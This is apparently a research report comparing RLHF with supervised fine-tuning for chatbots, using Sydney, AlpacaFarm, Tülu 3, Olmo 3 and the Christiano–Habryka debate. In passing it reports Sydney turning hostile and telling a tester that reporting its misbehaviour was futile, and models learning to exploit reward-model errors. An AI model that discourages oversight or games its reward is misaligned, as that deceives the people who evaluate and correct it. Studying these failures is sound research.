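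In Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus discussed several other explanations that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had suggested at the time. Microsoft might have found ChatGPT's filter too annoying for a search engine, turned it off to learn what would go wrong, or expected written instructions in the prompt to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have applied an existing RLHF model to a newer base model and found that the combination didn't work. The public evidence suggests that the February version probably had little or no RLHF, but no published description of its training rules out more extensive use.

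#### Why a supervised chatbot might go wrong this way

Sydney's behaviour can plausibly be connected with supervised training, because a model trained on good conversations learns how to continue a good conversation. If one of its replies is slightly hostile, the model must then continue a conversation unlike any in its training, and the most likely continuation of a quarrel is more quarrelling. If each reply had a 2% chance of going wrong and the model never recovered, 94% of conversations would still be on course after three replies, but only 74% after 15.

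Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem because the model trains on its own replies and learns that the bad ones score poorly. Some safety researchers therefore took Sydney as a demonstration of what RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. They thought Microsoft had used the next best method and ended up with a product hardly fit to sell.

But supervised training can also teach a model to recover. BlenderBot 3's training data included conversations in which a speaker responds gracefully when told a remark was offensive. Microsoft could have collected similar examples of calm replies to angry users, and it had reason to know they were needed. Logs from November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, appear to show Sydney telling a test user that reporting its misbehaviour was futile. Parakhin nevertheless said that a year of trials, mostly in India and Indonesia, had produced no complaints of this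 kind. He also said most conversations lasted only one to three turns, which would have hidden a fault that got worse as conversations went on.

For these reasons, others blamed poor supervised data, and pointed out that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. The comparison shows that supervised tuning doesn't have to produce repetition. It is less convincing about hostility, because Google had not exposed LaMDA to large numbers of people trying to provoke it, and few people held long, personal conversations with text-davinci-002.

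Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. It had a stronger base model and could search the web, so it could find posts about its own behaviour and respond to the people who wrote them. ChatGPT had problems too. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were both having to calm people's fears.

Bad outputs were Sydney's main obstacle, but they didn't stop Microsoft from releasing it or make the company shut it down. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then relaxed the limit as it made changes. This suggests that a hastily tuned chatbot with a powerful base model can embarrass its owner. Finding out whether careful supervised tuning would have left the same faults requires comparing it with RLHF when both start from the same model.

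## How much does RLHF add to good supervised tuning?

When both methods start from the same model, people clearly prefer the answers after RLHF, but supervised tuning has usually produced most of the improvement before RLHF begins. There is much less evidence that RLHF makes a model safer than good supervised data can. In the 2022 InstructGPT comparison, raters preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time, which is near the top of the range that later experiments suggest.

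Few of those experiments use RLHF in its original form. Developers have often replaced the human raters with language models, or the reinforcement learning with something simpler. "Preference training" here means any method that trains a model on judgments of which response is better.

### Two projects from 2023

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several training methods in *AlpacaFarm*, using the same base model and the same human judgments for each. They first tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's instruction-answer pairs. The tuned model then wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers chose the better one, for about $3,000 in total. To test the resulting models, crowdworkers compared their answers to 805 requests with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

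| Version of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 6.5 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000, then on the preferred response in each pair | 37.9 |
| SFT on 10,000, then on responses a reward model scored highest | 45.7 |
| SFT on 10,000, choosing the best of 1,024 responses | 50.7 |
| SFT on 10,000, then RLHF | 55.1 |

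Supervised tuning accounts for 38 points of the 49-point rise from the base model to the RLHF model. RLHF added the other 11, which were hard to get any other way. Five times as many supervised examples brought no improvement, so the model had apparently learned what it could from that data.

Part of the RLHF gain came from length. The supervised model's answers averaged 278 characters, and RLHF more than doubled that. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the supervised model listed them in a sentence, while the RLHF model explained each one. Many users would find the longer answer more helpful, but crowdworkers also tended to prefer longer answers in general. Training too long against the reward model lowered the win rate, because the model learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

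The supervised baseline also had indirect help from RLHF, since Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, the same model it was compared against. RLHF might have added more to a baseline trained on answers written by people, or less if those answers were better than the model's.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers had compared 180 of them with the supervised model's outputs and found that the outputs were often about as good. They put the effort into collecting comparisons of model responses instead, and gathered more than 1.4 million in weekly batches, using responses from the latest version of the model.

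Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, none of them about coding or reasoning. Llama 2 won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, so the two were about even. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest Llama 2 won more than 60% of the time. These results show that Meta's whole process worked, but not how much of its success a larger set of demonstrations could have matched.

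RLHF also didn't solve every conversational problem. Meta's early RLHF models stopped following standing instructions, such as to play a character, after a few turns. Meta fixed this with further supervised tuning on conversations the model had generated, after which it followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

### Scores after each stage of newer recipes

Some open projects now publish a model's scores after every stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and used three stages:

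- SFT on about 939,000 prompts.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The preferences were synthetic.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is correct. No one's preferences are involved, so improvements at this stage aren't evidence for RLHF.

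| Test | Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2 win rate) | 8 billion | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | 70 billion | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| | 405 billion | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 8 billion | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | 70 billion | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| | 405 billion | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
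| | 70 billion | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| | 405 billion | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| | 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| | 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Nearly all the improvement in chat after SFT came from preference training. AlpacaEval uses a language model as judge, but it adjusts for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain gains of about 20 points. In mathematics, preference training helped the two smaller models by 9 or 10 points but hurt the largest, which then gained 7 points from training on checked answers. Neither stage improved coding scores much.

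The Allen Institute for AI used the same three stages to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's chat win rate from 69.1% to 78.6% and its score on a coding test from 75.8 to 81.9. Reinforcement learning came next, and three of its four kinds of prompt had answers that a program could check. It raised the score on a test of exact instruction following from 34.4 to 47.6 but lowered the chat win rate to 74.2%. When the team trained for three times as long, the instruction-following score reached 68.1 and the chat win rate fell to 69.1%, its level after SFT. Automatically checked rewards are therefore no substitute for preference training in conversation, and too much training on them can undo its gains.

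*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, isolates the effect of reinforcement learning against a reward model. The team tuned a 106-billion-parameter base model on nine million examples, then put it through six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. RLHF came last, with a public reward model and no new human ratings. It raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other scores the team monitored, in mathematics and instruction following, moved by at most 1.3 points.

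Getting even that result took some care. When Chang and colleagues tried more varied prompts, the reward model couldn't score the responses reliably, and the model's scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They settled on simpler prompts and ran RLHF last to limit how long the model could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

These recipes probably understate how much preference training would have helped a laboratory in 2022, because their supervised data already includes responses from models trained on preferences. Tülu 3's data includes 100,000 conversations with GPT-4, and Rufus-Air's comes largely from public datasets of responses from other companies' finished models.

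### Why preferences help

One possible reason is that preference data includes bad answers. The Olmo team tested this by taking a supervised 7-billion-parameter model and training it further on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers in DPO, pairing each with a worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the average rose to 72.9. The team's explanation is that the good answers were no better than those the model had already studied, so it had nothing more to learn by copying them, but it could still learn from how they differed from the bad ones.

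The researchers in that experiment assumed that the larger model's answers were better, so no person or model had to judge them. The experiment also measured mostly reasoning, mathematics and code rather than conversation. Training on bad examples doesn't always help. For example, Dubois and colleagues labelled each training response as preferred or not preferred, then asked the model for preferred ones. With simulated judges, this did worse than supervised tuning alone.

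Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation, that judging is easier than writing, against several others on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model directly on preference data with DPO. For another, they used the same data to train a reward model, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The second method consistently produced better results, although both used the same human judgments, starting model and training algorithm.

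Extra practice didn't explain the difference, since nearly tripling the number of posts the model practised on brought almost no improvement. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size, as you would expect if summaries are easier to judge than to write. Similarly, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning guided by a 20-billion-parameter judge produced a better model than supervised training on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model, and avoided the losses in mathematics that the supervised training caused.

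Other researchers put more weight on training the model on its own current outputs, known as on-policy data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to reason more briefly. Both used the same supervised objective, but one kept generating new training data as the model learned and the other used a fixed dataset. The model trained on new data shortened its reasoning without losing accuracy, while the one trained on the fixed dataset shortened its reasoning only modestly and became much less accurate. The paper concludes that fresh data matters more than complex objectives. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a form of supervised tuning in which the model samples its own next token at each step.

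Swamy and colleagues doubt that on-policy data explains the advantage by itself, since scores from a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons add no new information. An ordinary language model can't delete what it has written, so they also question the common argument that models need to practise recovering from their mistakes.

The two sides partly describe different situations. Meta kept collecting people's judgments of the latest model's responses, so each batch contained new information. Its researchers warned that a reward model quickly becomes inaccurate without such updates. Swamy and colleagues never updated their reward model this way. On-policy data probably helps most when both the text and the judgments are new. No experiment has yet separated all three explanations in an ordinary chat model.

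All of these methods require that the model sometimes produces a better answer than usual. If it answers a certain request well 40% of the time, four attempts will include at least one good answer 87% of the time, and a judge can reward it. If every attempt contains the same mistake, the judge has no better answer to reward. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found such a case. They tuned a model on 1,200 demonstrations of how to diagnose faults in AI training systems, which raised its score on the harder problems from 0.31 to 0.79. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker then added 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the remaining mistakes were the same on every attempt.

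### Does RLHF mainly prevent bad answers?

One suggestion from the debates of 2023 was that supervised tuning and RLHF produce similarly good answers, and that RLHF's advantage is in avoiding bad ones. This would matter for a public product, because one disastrous answer in a thousand barely changes the win rate but may put the company in the news, as happened to Microsoft with Sydney.

Preference training made typical answers noticeably better in almost every experiment above, so the first half of the suggestion is hard to defend. Whether the second half is true depends on what counts as bad.

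Supervised tuning accounts for most of the reduction in unsafe answers to harmful requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 models from different stages of training on two sets of these requests, and used another language model to judge whether each answer gave real help. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter models. "Instruct" models answer directly, and "Think" models reason first.

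| Model and stage | SORRY-Bench (%) | AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both kinds of model, and neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model after SFT alone. Tülu 3's safety score also fell after DPO at all three sizes, by 2 to 6 points. But the Olmo team's own safety score for the 7-billion-parameter Think model rose from 65.8 after SFT to 70.7 at the end.

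Much smaller models give similar results. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), adding DPO to a supervised model with 350 million parameters raised its helpfulness score from 56 to 66 but lowered its harmlessness score from 48 to 44. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian-Portuguese model with a billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. The attempts failed even when the model learned to tell the better response from the worse one in training, so the developers turned to supervised safety examples instead.

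Preference training pushes a model towards whatever the judges reward. If they mostly reward helpfulness, the training can weaken refusals that the model learned earlier. Meta avoided this by asking people to write prompts that might provoke harmful answers, and by training a separate reward model for safety. Its researchers found that a few thousand safe demonstrations were enough for the model to write detailed refusals, often better than the annotators' own. They then used preference training for the difficult cases.

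They report that this nearly eliminated the worst responses while leaving helpfulness unchanged. This is the best evidence for the 2023 suggestion, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers compared RLHF with and without the provocative prompts, and did not compare RLHF against supervised tuning. They also measured safety with the same reward model they had used in training, which would naturally give high scores to a model trained to maximize them. They show an early supervised version writing a scam email that asks for $10,000, which the final model refuses to do, but this is a single example, and the final model was trained on far more safety data.

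The evidence supports the suggestion better for falsehoods. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and DPO raised Tülu 3's score on it from 46.8 to 56.1 at 8 billion parameters and from 55.7 to 67.9 at 70 billion. Scores on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, stayed the same or fell slightly. The models hadn't learned more facts, so they had probably become less likely to give a popular wrong answer.

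Preference training also seems to help when users' messages pull a model away from its developer's standing instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tests how reliably models follow such instructions. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored higher on all five reported measures after SFT and DPO than after SFT alone, by about 2 to 45 points. However, Meta had already tuned the model, so this is not a clean comparison of supervised and preference training.

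None of these tests covers long, personal conversations like those in which Sydney went wrong. Single harmful requests are much easier to test, and a company without RLHF could have taught a model to handle many of them well with supervised examples, if it had made the effort to collect them. Tülu 3's supervised data included about 111,000 prompts on safety and refusals, while LIMA's had only a handful.

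### Cheaper ways to use preferences

A laboratory that has collected preferences can benefit from them without reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes a simpler route in which a developer tunes a model on instructions, trains a reward model, and uses its scores to select better training data.

The simplest method, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. As with LaMDA, the model writes several responses and the user sees only the one that scores highest. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, this gained about 6 points, compared with 11 for RLHF. Sixteen responses worked as well as 1,024, with a win rate of 51%. Generating that many would be expensive for a free public service, but laboratories could have used the method in 2022.

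To avoid that running cost, a developer can train the model on its best responses. This needs only ordinary supervised learning once the responses have been scored, and OpenAI used a version of it for text-davinci-002. The evidence on how well it works is mixed:

- In *AlpacaFarm*, one round of training on the highest-scoring responses added 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on the crowdworkers' choices lowered the win rate, perhaps because the better of two responses can still be poor, a problem OpenAI had avoided by using only top-rated ones.
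- Meta relied on this method alone for the first several rounds of what it called RLHF, and added a standard reinforcement learning algorithm only after the fourth version. By the third, its own reward models already preferred Llama 2 to ChatGPT for both helpfulness and safety.

Meta had a much larger model, over a hundred times as many comparisons, and several rounds of sampling, judging and retraining. The repetition probably matters a good deal, because each round starts from a better model and so produces better responses to choose from. But Meta's third version became worse at writing rhymes, and the researchers corrected this by bringing back the best responses from earlier rounds.

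DPO is now the most popular of these substitutes in open projects, but researchers published it only in 2023. It uses the same loss as a reward model, with one change. Let π be the model in training, π₀ the supervised model it started from, and *y*₁ the response that the judge preferred to *y*₂. Then the loss for a prompt *x* is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

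DPO replaces the reward model's score with the change in how likely the language model is to write the response, multiplied by a constant β. Training therefore makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one, without a separate reward model or new samples. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment with simulated judges, DPO and RLHF both scored 46.8%. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for Tülu 3 because it was simpler and cheaper than reinforcement learning.

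In 2022, a laboratory without a reinforcement learning pipeline could have sampled several responses and either picked the best one or trained on the best ones. Both methods would have required human judgments of model outputs, so they show that reinforcement learning could be replaced, with some loss of quality, but not that human preferences could be.

### How large is the gain?

Most of these projects compared each version of a model with a fixed opponent instead of with each other. If the supervised version beats the opponent with probability *a* and the preference-trained version with probability *b*, a rough estimate of how often the second would beat the first is

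$$p = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{b}{1-b} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

Like the earlier sums with log-odds, this assumes that quality fits on a single scale, so the larger figures below may be too high.

| Model | Preference method | Judge | Win rate over the version before it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | RLHF | People | 73 (measured) |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | RLHF | People | 61 |
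| Tülu 3, 8 billion | DPO | Language model | 78 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | DPO | Language model | 73 |
| Tülu 3, 405 billion | DPO | Language model | 69 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | DPO | Language model | 57 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | DPO | Language model | 62 |
| Rufus-Air, difficult prompts | RLHF | Language model | 62 |
| Rufus-Air, creative writing | RLHF | Language model | 64 |

For open-ended requests, a reasonable range for the preference-trained model's win rate against the supervised model is 55% to 75%, where 50% would mean that preference training added nothing. At 55%, a user comparing answers side by side would often not notice a difference. At 75%, the preference-trained model would win three times as often as it lost.

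The gain from RLHF tends to be small when the supervised data is plentiful and comes from models that have already had preference training, as with Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air. It can disappear on narrow tasks with definite answers, especially if the model makes the same mistakes every time. It is larger when people want writing or advice, when the demonstrations are few or mediocre, and when the preference judgments cover many more real requests than the demonstrations. Those conditions describe OpenAI's situation in 2022 fairly well, so a competitor relying on demonstrations alone would probably have lost 65% to 75% of comparisons with an RLHF model built on the same base, which is the upper half of the range.

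## How soon would labs have had a chat-ready model without RLHF?

Without RLHF, labs would probably have had a chat-ready model within a year, and perhaps within a few months, though it would have been worse than ChatGPT. The closest thing to a published debate on the question was an early 2023 exchange between Paul Christiano, who led early RLHF work at OpenAI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. They disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT and about who else would have developed it. People who built ChatGPT have since given accounts that help settle parts of the argument.

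### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

In January 2023, Christiano defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some safety researchers thought this work had caused harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable, which would bring dangerous systems sooner. Christiano (2023) replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning (supervised tuning on demonstrations) worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important, but thought that other people would have developed it by then anyway.

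Habryka found this hard to believe two months after ChatGPT's release. He said RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so it deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, since no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline in the two and a half years since GPT-3's release (he said a year and a half). He didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

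Christiano disputed both points. He had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, was only modestly better than the supervised text-davinci-002. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, that it had made the model easy to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good even if others hadn't.

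Habryka thought RLHF was much more flexible than training on written examples. He thought controversial outputs had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that writing enough good examples to prevent them would have been far more painful than using RLHF. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the earlier chatbots' base models were much weaker than GPT-3.5. Habryka also considered Schulman a poor example, because Schulman was motivated partly by safety. He would have been more convinced by RLHF teams at organizations with no link to Christiano's. When Microsoft's Sydney misbehaved in February, Habryka took that as evidence for his view, though it is unclear whether Sydney had RLHF.

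Christiano said RLHF was going to happen sooner or later, and that doing it before it was commercially important let safety researchers start on harder problems. He never claimed that his work made no difference to timing. Habryka pointed out that defenders of RLHF research often made two claims that were in tension, that others would have done it and that it probably wouldn't have happened without them. Christiano's position is consistent if other labs would have developed RLHF, or an adequate substitute, by the time they needed it for a product. Whether they would have depends on what they were doing in 2022.

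### What their numbers refer to

Both men gave estimates in days or weeks, but these are about the arrival of powerful AI, meaning systems that could transform society, not about when a lab would have had a chatbot.

| Who | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A few days | How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 |
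| Christiano | Less than 1 week | The effect of a 2–5% rise in AI investment lasting one year |
| Christiano | 1–2 weeks | The effect of a 2–5% rise in total AI investment |
| Christiano | 1–4 weeks | How much later powerful AI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| Habryka | 8–16 weeks | How much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of ChatGPT |

The investment figures come from Habryka's guess that ChatGPT caused an extra $10 billion of spending on AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but accepted it when he learned that Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, including spending inside companies such as Google.

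They still disagreed about what effect the money would have. Habryka thought it would go more directly towards powerful AI than most AI spending does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective. He also thought it possible that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition between Google and Microsoft. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

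Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figure implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's figure for RLHF would be well below his estimate of one to four weeks, since he thought a supervised ChatGPT would have done nearly as well. He was assessing his own work when he estimated its effect at a few days, and he called that estimate a wild guess.

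A long delay to chatbots could still have delayed powerful AI only briefly. Christiano thought the public would probably have discovered what language models could do by the time GPT-4 came out, which was less than four months after ChatGPT. On his view, delaying that discovery by about four months would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

### Was DeepMind's Sparrow an independent effort?

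DeepMind, Google's sister company, had an RLHF chatbot two months before ChatGPT. If its researchers had developed it independently, Habryka's claim about other labs would be wrong.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot for answering factual questions. The team started with Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, and a prompt that demonstrated good conversation. Raters chose the best of several replies and, in a separate task, tried to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as a rule against threats. The team trained reward models on both kinds of judgment and used them for reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence.

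Raters preferred Sparrow to versions that used only prompting, reranking or supervised learning. When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. On factual questions, though, reinforcement learning added little. With the best of eight replies chosen for each model, raters judged 71% of the prompted model's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported by the evidence, compared with 76% after supervised tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. The supervised version also relied on human preferences, because reward models chose among its replies.

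#### The connection with OpenAI

Geoffrey Irving was one of the project's three supervisors. According to Christiano, Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, and in 2018 he started the larger team that first applied RLHF to language models. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. The team was called Reflection, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, and Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, places it on the safety side of the company, separate from capabilities work.

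Irving was still a safety researcher at DeepMind. Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, introduces him as the leader of its scalable alignment team, which worked on getting capable AI systems to do what people want even when people find that hard to judge. In the Sparrow paper, Glaese and colleagues say they chose dialogue partly to gain experience for a longer-term plan in which AI systems would help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other, which Irving had proposed while at OpenAI. The team took its cycle of collecting ratings and retraining from OpenAI's summarization work, and its goals of helpfulness and harmlessness from Anthropic.

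Sparrow was therefore not an independent effort, and Habryka's claim mostly holds. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are known to have trained general dialogue or instruction models with RLHF before ChatGPT. At all three, the work came from people who had worked on safety at OpenAI or from teams they led.

Other people might still have been able to do it. Six researchers other than Irving designed Sparrow's reinforcement learning, so DeepMind had plenty of the necessary skill. Ouyang and colleagues also cite research by other groups that had used human feedback as a reward for translation by 2018 and for dialogue by 2019. Outsiders lacked a reason to apply the method to a large general-purpose model. A successful supervised chatbot with embarrassing faults might have given them one.

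Sparrow also shows that RLHF was not enough to get a chatbot released. Its developers wrote that their rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage", and DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public.

### What ChatGPT's builders have said

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5, an outsider could have made something "decently close". But he didn't think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because even excellent answers are hard for a model to imitate if it could not have written them itself. Without reinforcement learning, a developer would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's outputs and training it on the edited versions. He thought this could have come "pretty close",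 though it would not have been easy.

His answer is the most direct testimony on whether supervised tuning would have sufficed, and it falls between the two positions. He agrees with Christiano that a developer could have done without reinforcement learning. But the process he describes takes more work than collecting good dialogues once, and it shares RLHF's main advantage, which is that people respond to what the model writes, though nobody has to rank outputs. Meta's BlenderBot 3 team was already using a version of this process in 2022, when it trained on crowdworkers' corrections.

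#### RLHF was not the only difference

Schulman's account contradicts Habryka's statement that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training at the beginning of 2022 and was good at language and code. The team had also collected conversations, which Schulman said helped because labelers had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk but found it hard to know what "complete this text in a helpful way" meant. The resulting model had a more coherent personality and was better at recognizing its own limits.

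He compared ChatGPT with another instruction-following model, evidently text-davinci-003, that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before. He said that model would also have come decently close to ChatGPT in a chat interface. It was good at poetry and other writing but less accurate about facts and about its own limits. Both models were trained with RLHF, so something else must explain the difference, most likely the conversational data.

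Users' impressions at the time were mixed. One developer who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year said the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, and that the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear. But text-davinci-002 also had a better base model than GPT-3, so supervised tuning can't explain all of that improvement. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small conversational tests, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Neither user could separate the effect of RLHF from that of the conversational training.

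#### Would Schulman have done it anyway?

Schulman told Manke in a University of California interview that OpenAI's safety team had developed RLHF to get models to listen to people and try to do what they want. Around the time GPT-3 finished training, he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" because he saw the potential of that research. This gives Habryka some support, since Schulman joined an existing programme.

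But he also told Patel that he and his team switched to language models because of GPT-3. His team's next project in this area was WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. People naturally ask follow-up questions, so the team decided to make the next version conversational. That reasoning would have led them towards a chatbot even without RLHF.

#### A launch with low expectations

Schulman's team worked on the chat assistant for most of 2022, but after GPT-4 finished training that August, many people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The company used its whole instruction-following process, including RLHF, on the first tuned versions of GPT-4. According to Schulman, they sometimes gave amazing answers but also made things up and produced some "pretty unhinged outputs". So even with a much stronger base model, RLHF didn't produce a model ready for the public on the first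 attempt.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said of ChatGPT's launch that OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use it. Staff who had tried GPT-4 saw mostly flaws in GPT-3.5. Brockman wanted to get the computing infrastructure working before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and he didn't expect so many people to want the older model. The launch broke one system after another, including the login page.

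This supports Christiano's view that GPT-4 would have revealed the same abilities a few months later. It doesn't show that a supervised GPT-4 would have been fit to release in March, because the version OpenAI released had RLHF and about six months of further work after pretraining.

#### Google's account

In October 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave OpenAI credit for going first. According to NDTV, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many issues and that people would not yet have accepted it from Google.

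Pichai was imagining a world without ChatGPT, which is not quite the same as a world without RLHF. But Google had built LaMDA with supervised learning, so his statement is useful evidence that a lab outside OpenAI's circle was close to a chat-ready model. His estimate may be optimistic, though. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Google's managers reportedly responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and moving teams onto AI. Google still took until March 2023 to open Bard, so without that pressure "a few months" could easily have become a year.

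### The four things a lab needed

The rest of this section estimates how long after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 a lab would have released a general assistant that ordinary people found useful, even if it was noticeably worse than ChatGPT. The estimate is this report's own inference. It assumes that OpenAI still existed and trained the same base models, but that nobody had developed RLHF for language models by 2022. Labs could still collect human ratings and use them in simpler ways, as Google did for LaMDA.

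| What a lab needed | When someone outside safety teams had it | When they could have had it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable base model | Early 2022 (GPT-3.5) | About the same time |
| A method of instruction tuning | April to October 2021 (Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0) | 2020 or earlier |
| Open-ended data for an assistant | April 2023 (Dolly 2.0) | 2021, after a few months' work |
| A decision to release a chatbot | August and September 2022 (BlenderBot 3, Character.AI) | 2021 |

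The earliest realistic date for a chat-ready model depended on when labs had a good enough base model. GPT-3 was available from 2020, but a chatbot built on it would have been much less useful than one built on GPT-3.5, especially for programming. GPT-3.5 was ready in early 2022, and DeepMind had Chinchilla by September at the latest. In a later interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman says that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. His estimate shows how much depended on knowing what to build, but labs didn't have that hindsight at the time.

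**The tuning method** would not have delayed anyone, because outside researchers had already published it by the time GPT-3.5 was ready.

**Open-ended data** was missing, but labs needed only a small amount. OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstration prompts and 40 contractors. If each demonstration took 15 minutes and each contractor worked 30 hours a week, the team would have finished in under three weeks, or in about 11 weeks at an hour per demonstration. Hiring people, writing their instructions and checking their work would have taken longer, as would the repeated rounds of editing that Schulman thought necessary.

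Getting realistic requests was a separate problem, because people don't give instructions to a model that doesn't follow them. Ouyang and colleagues report that customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the regular GPT-3, so OpenAI had its labelers write the first ones, basing some on the uses people had described when they applied for API access. OpenAI then tuned a model on demonstrations and offered it to customers, who began sending their own instructions. None of these steps required preference ratings, and any company with a waiting list could have taken them.

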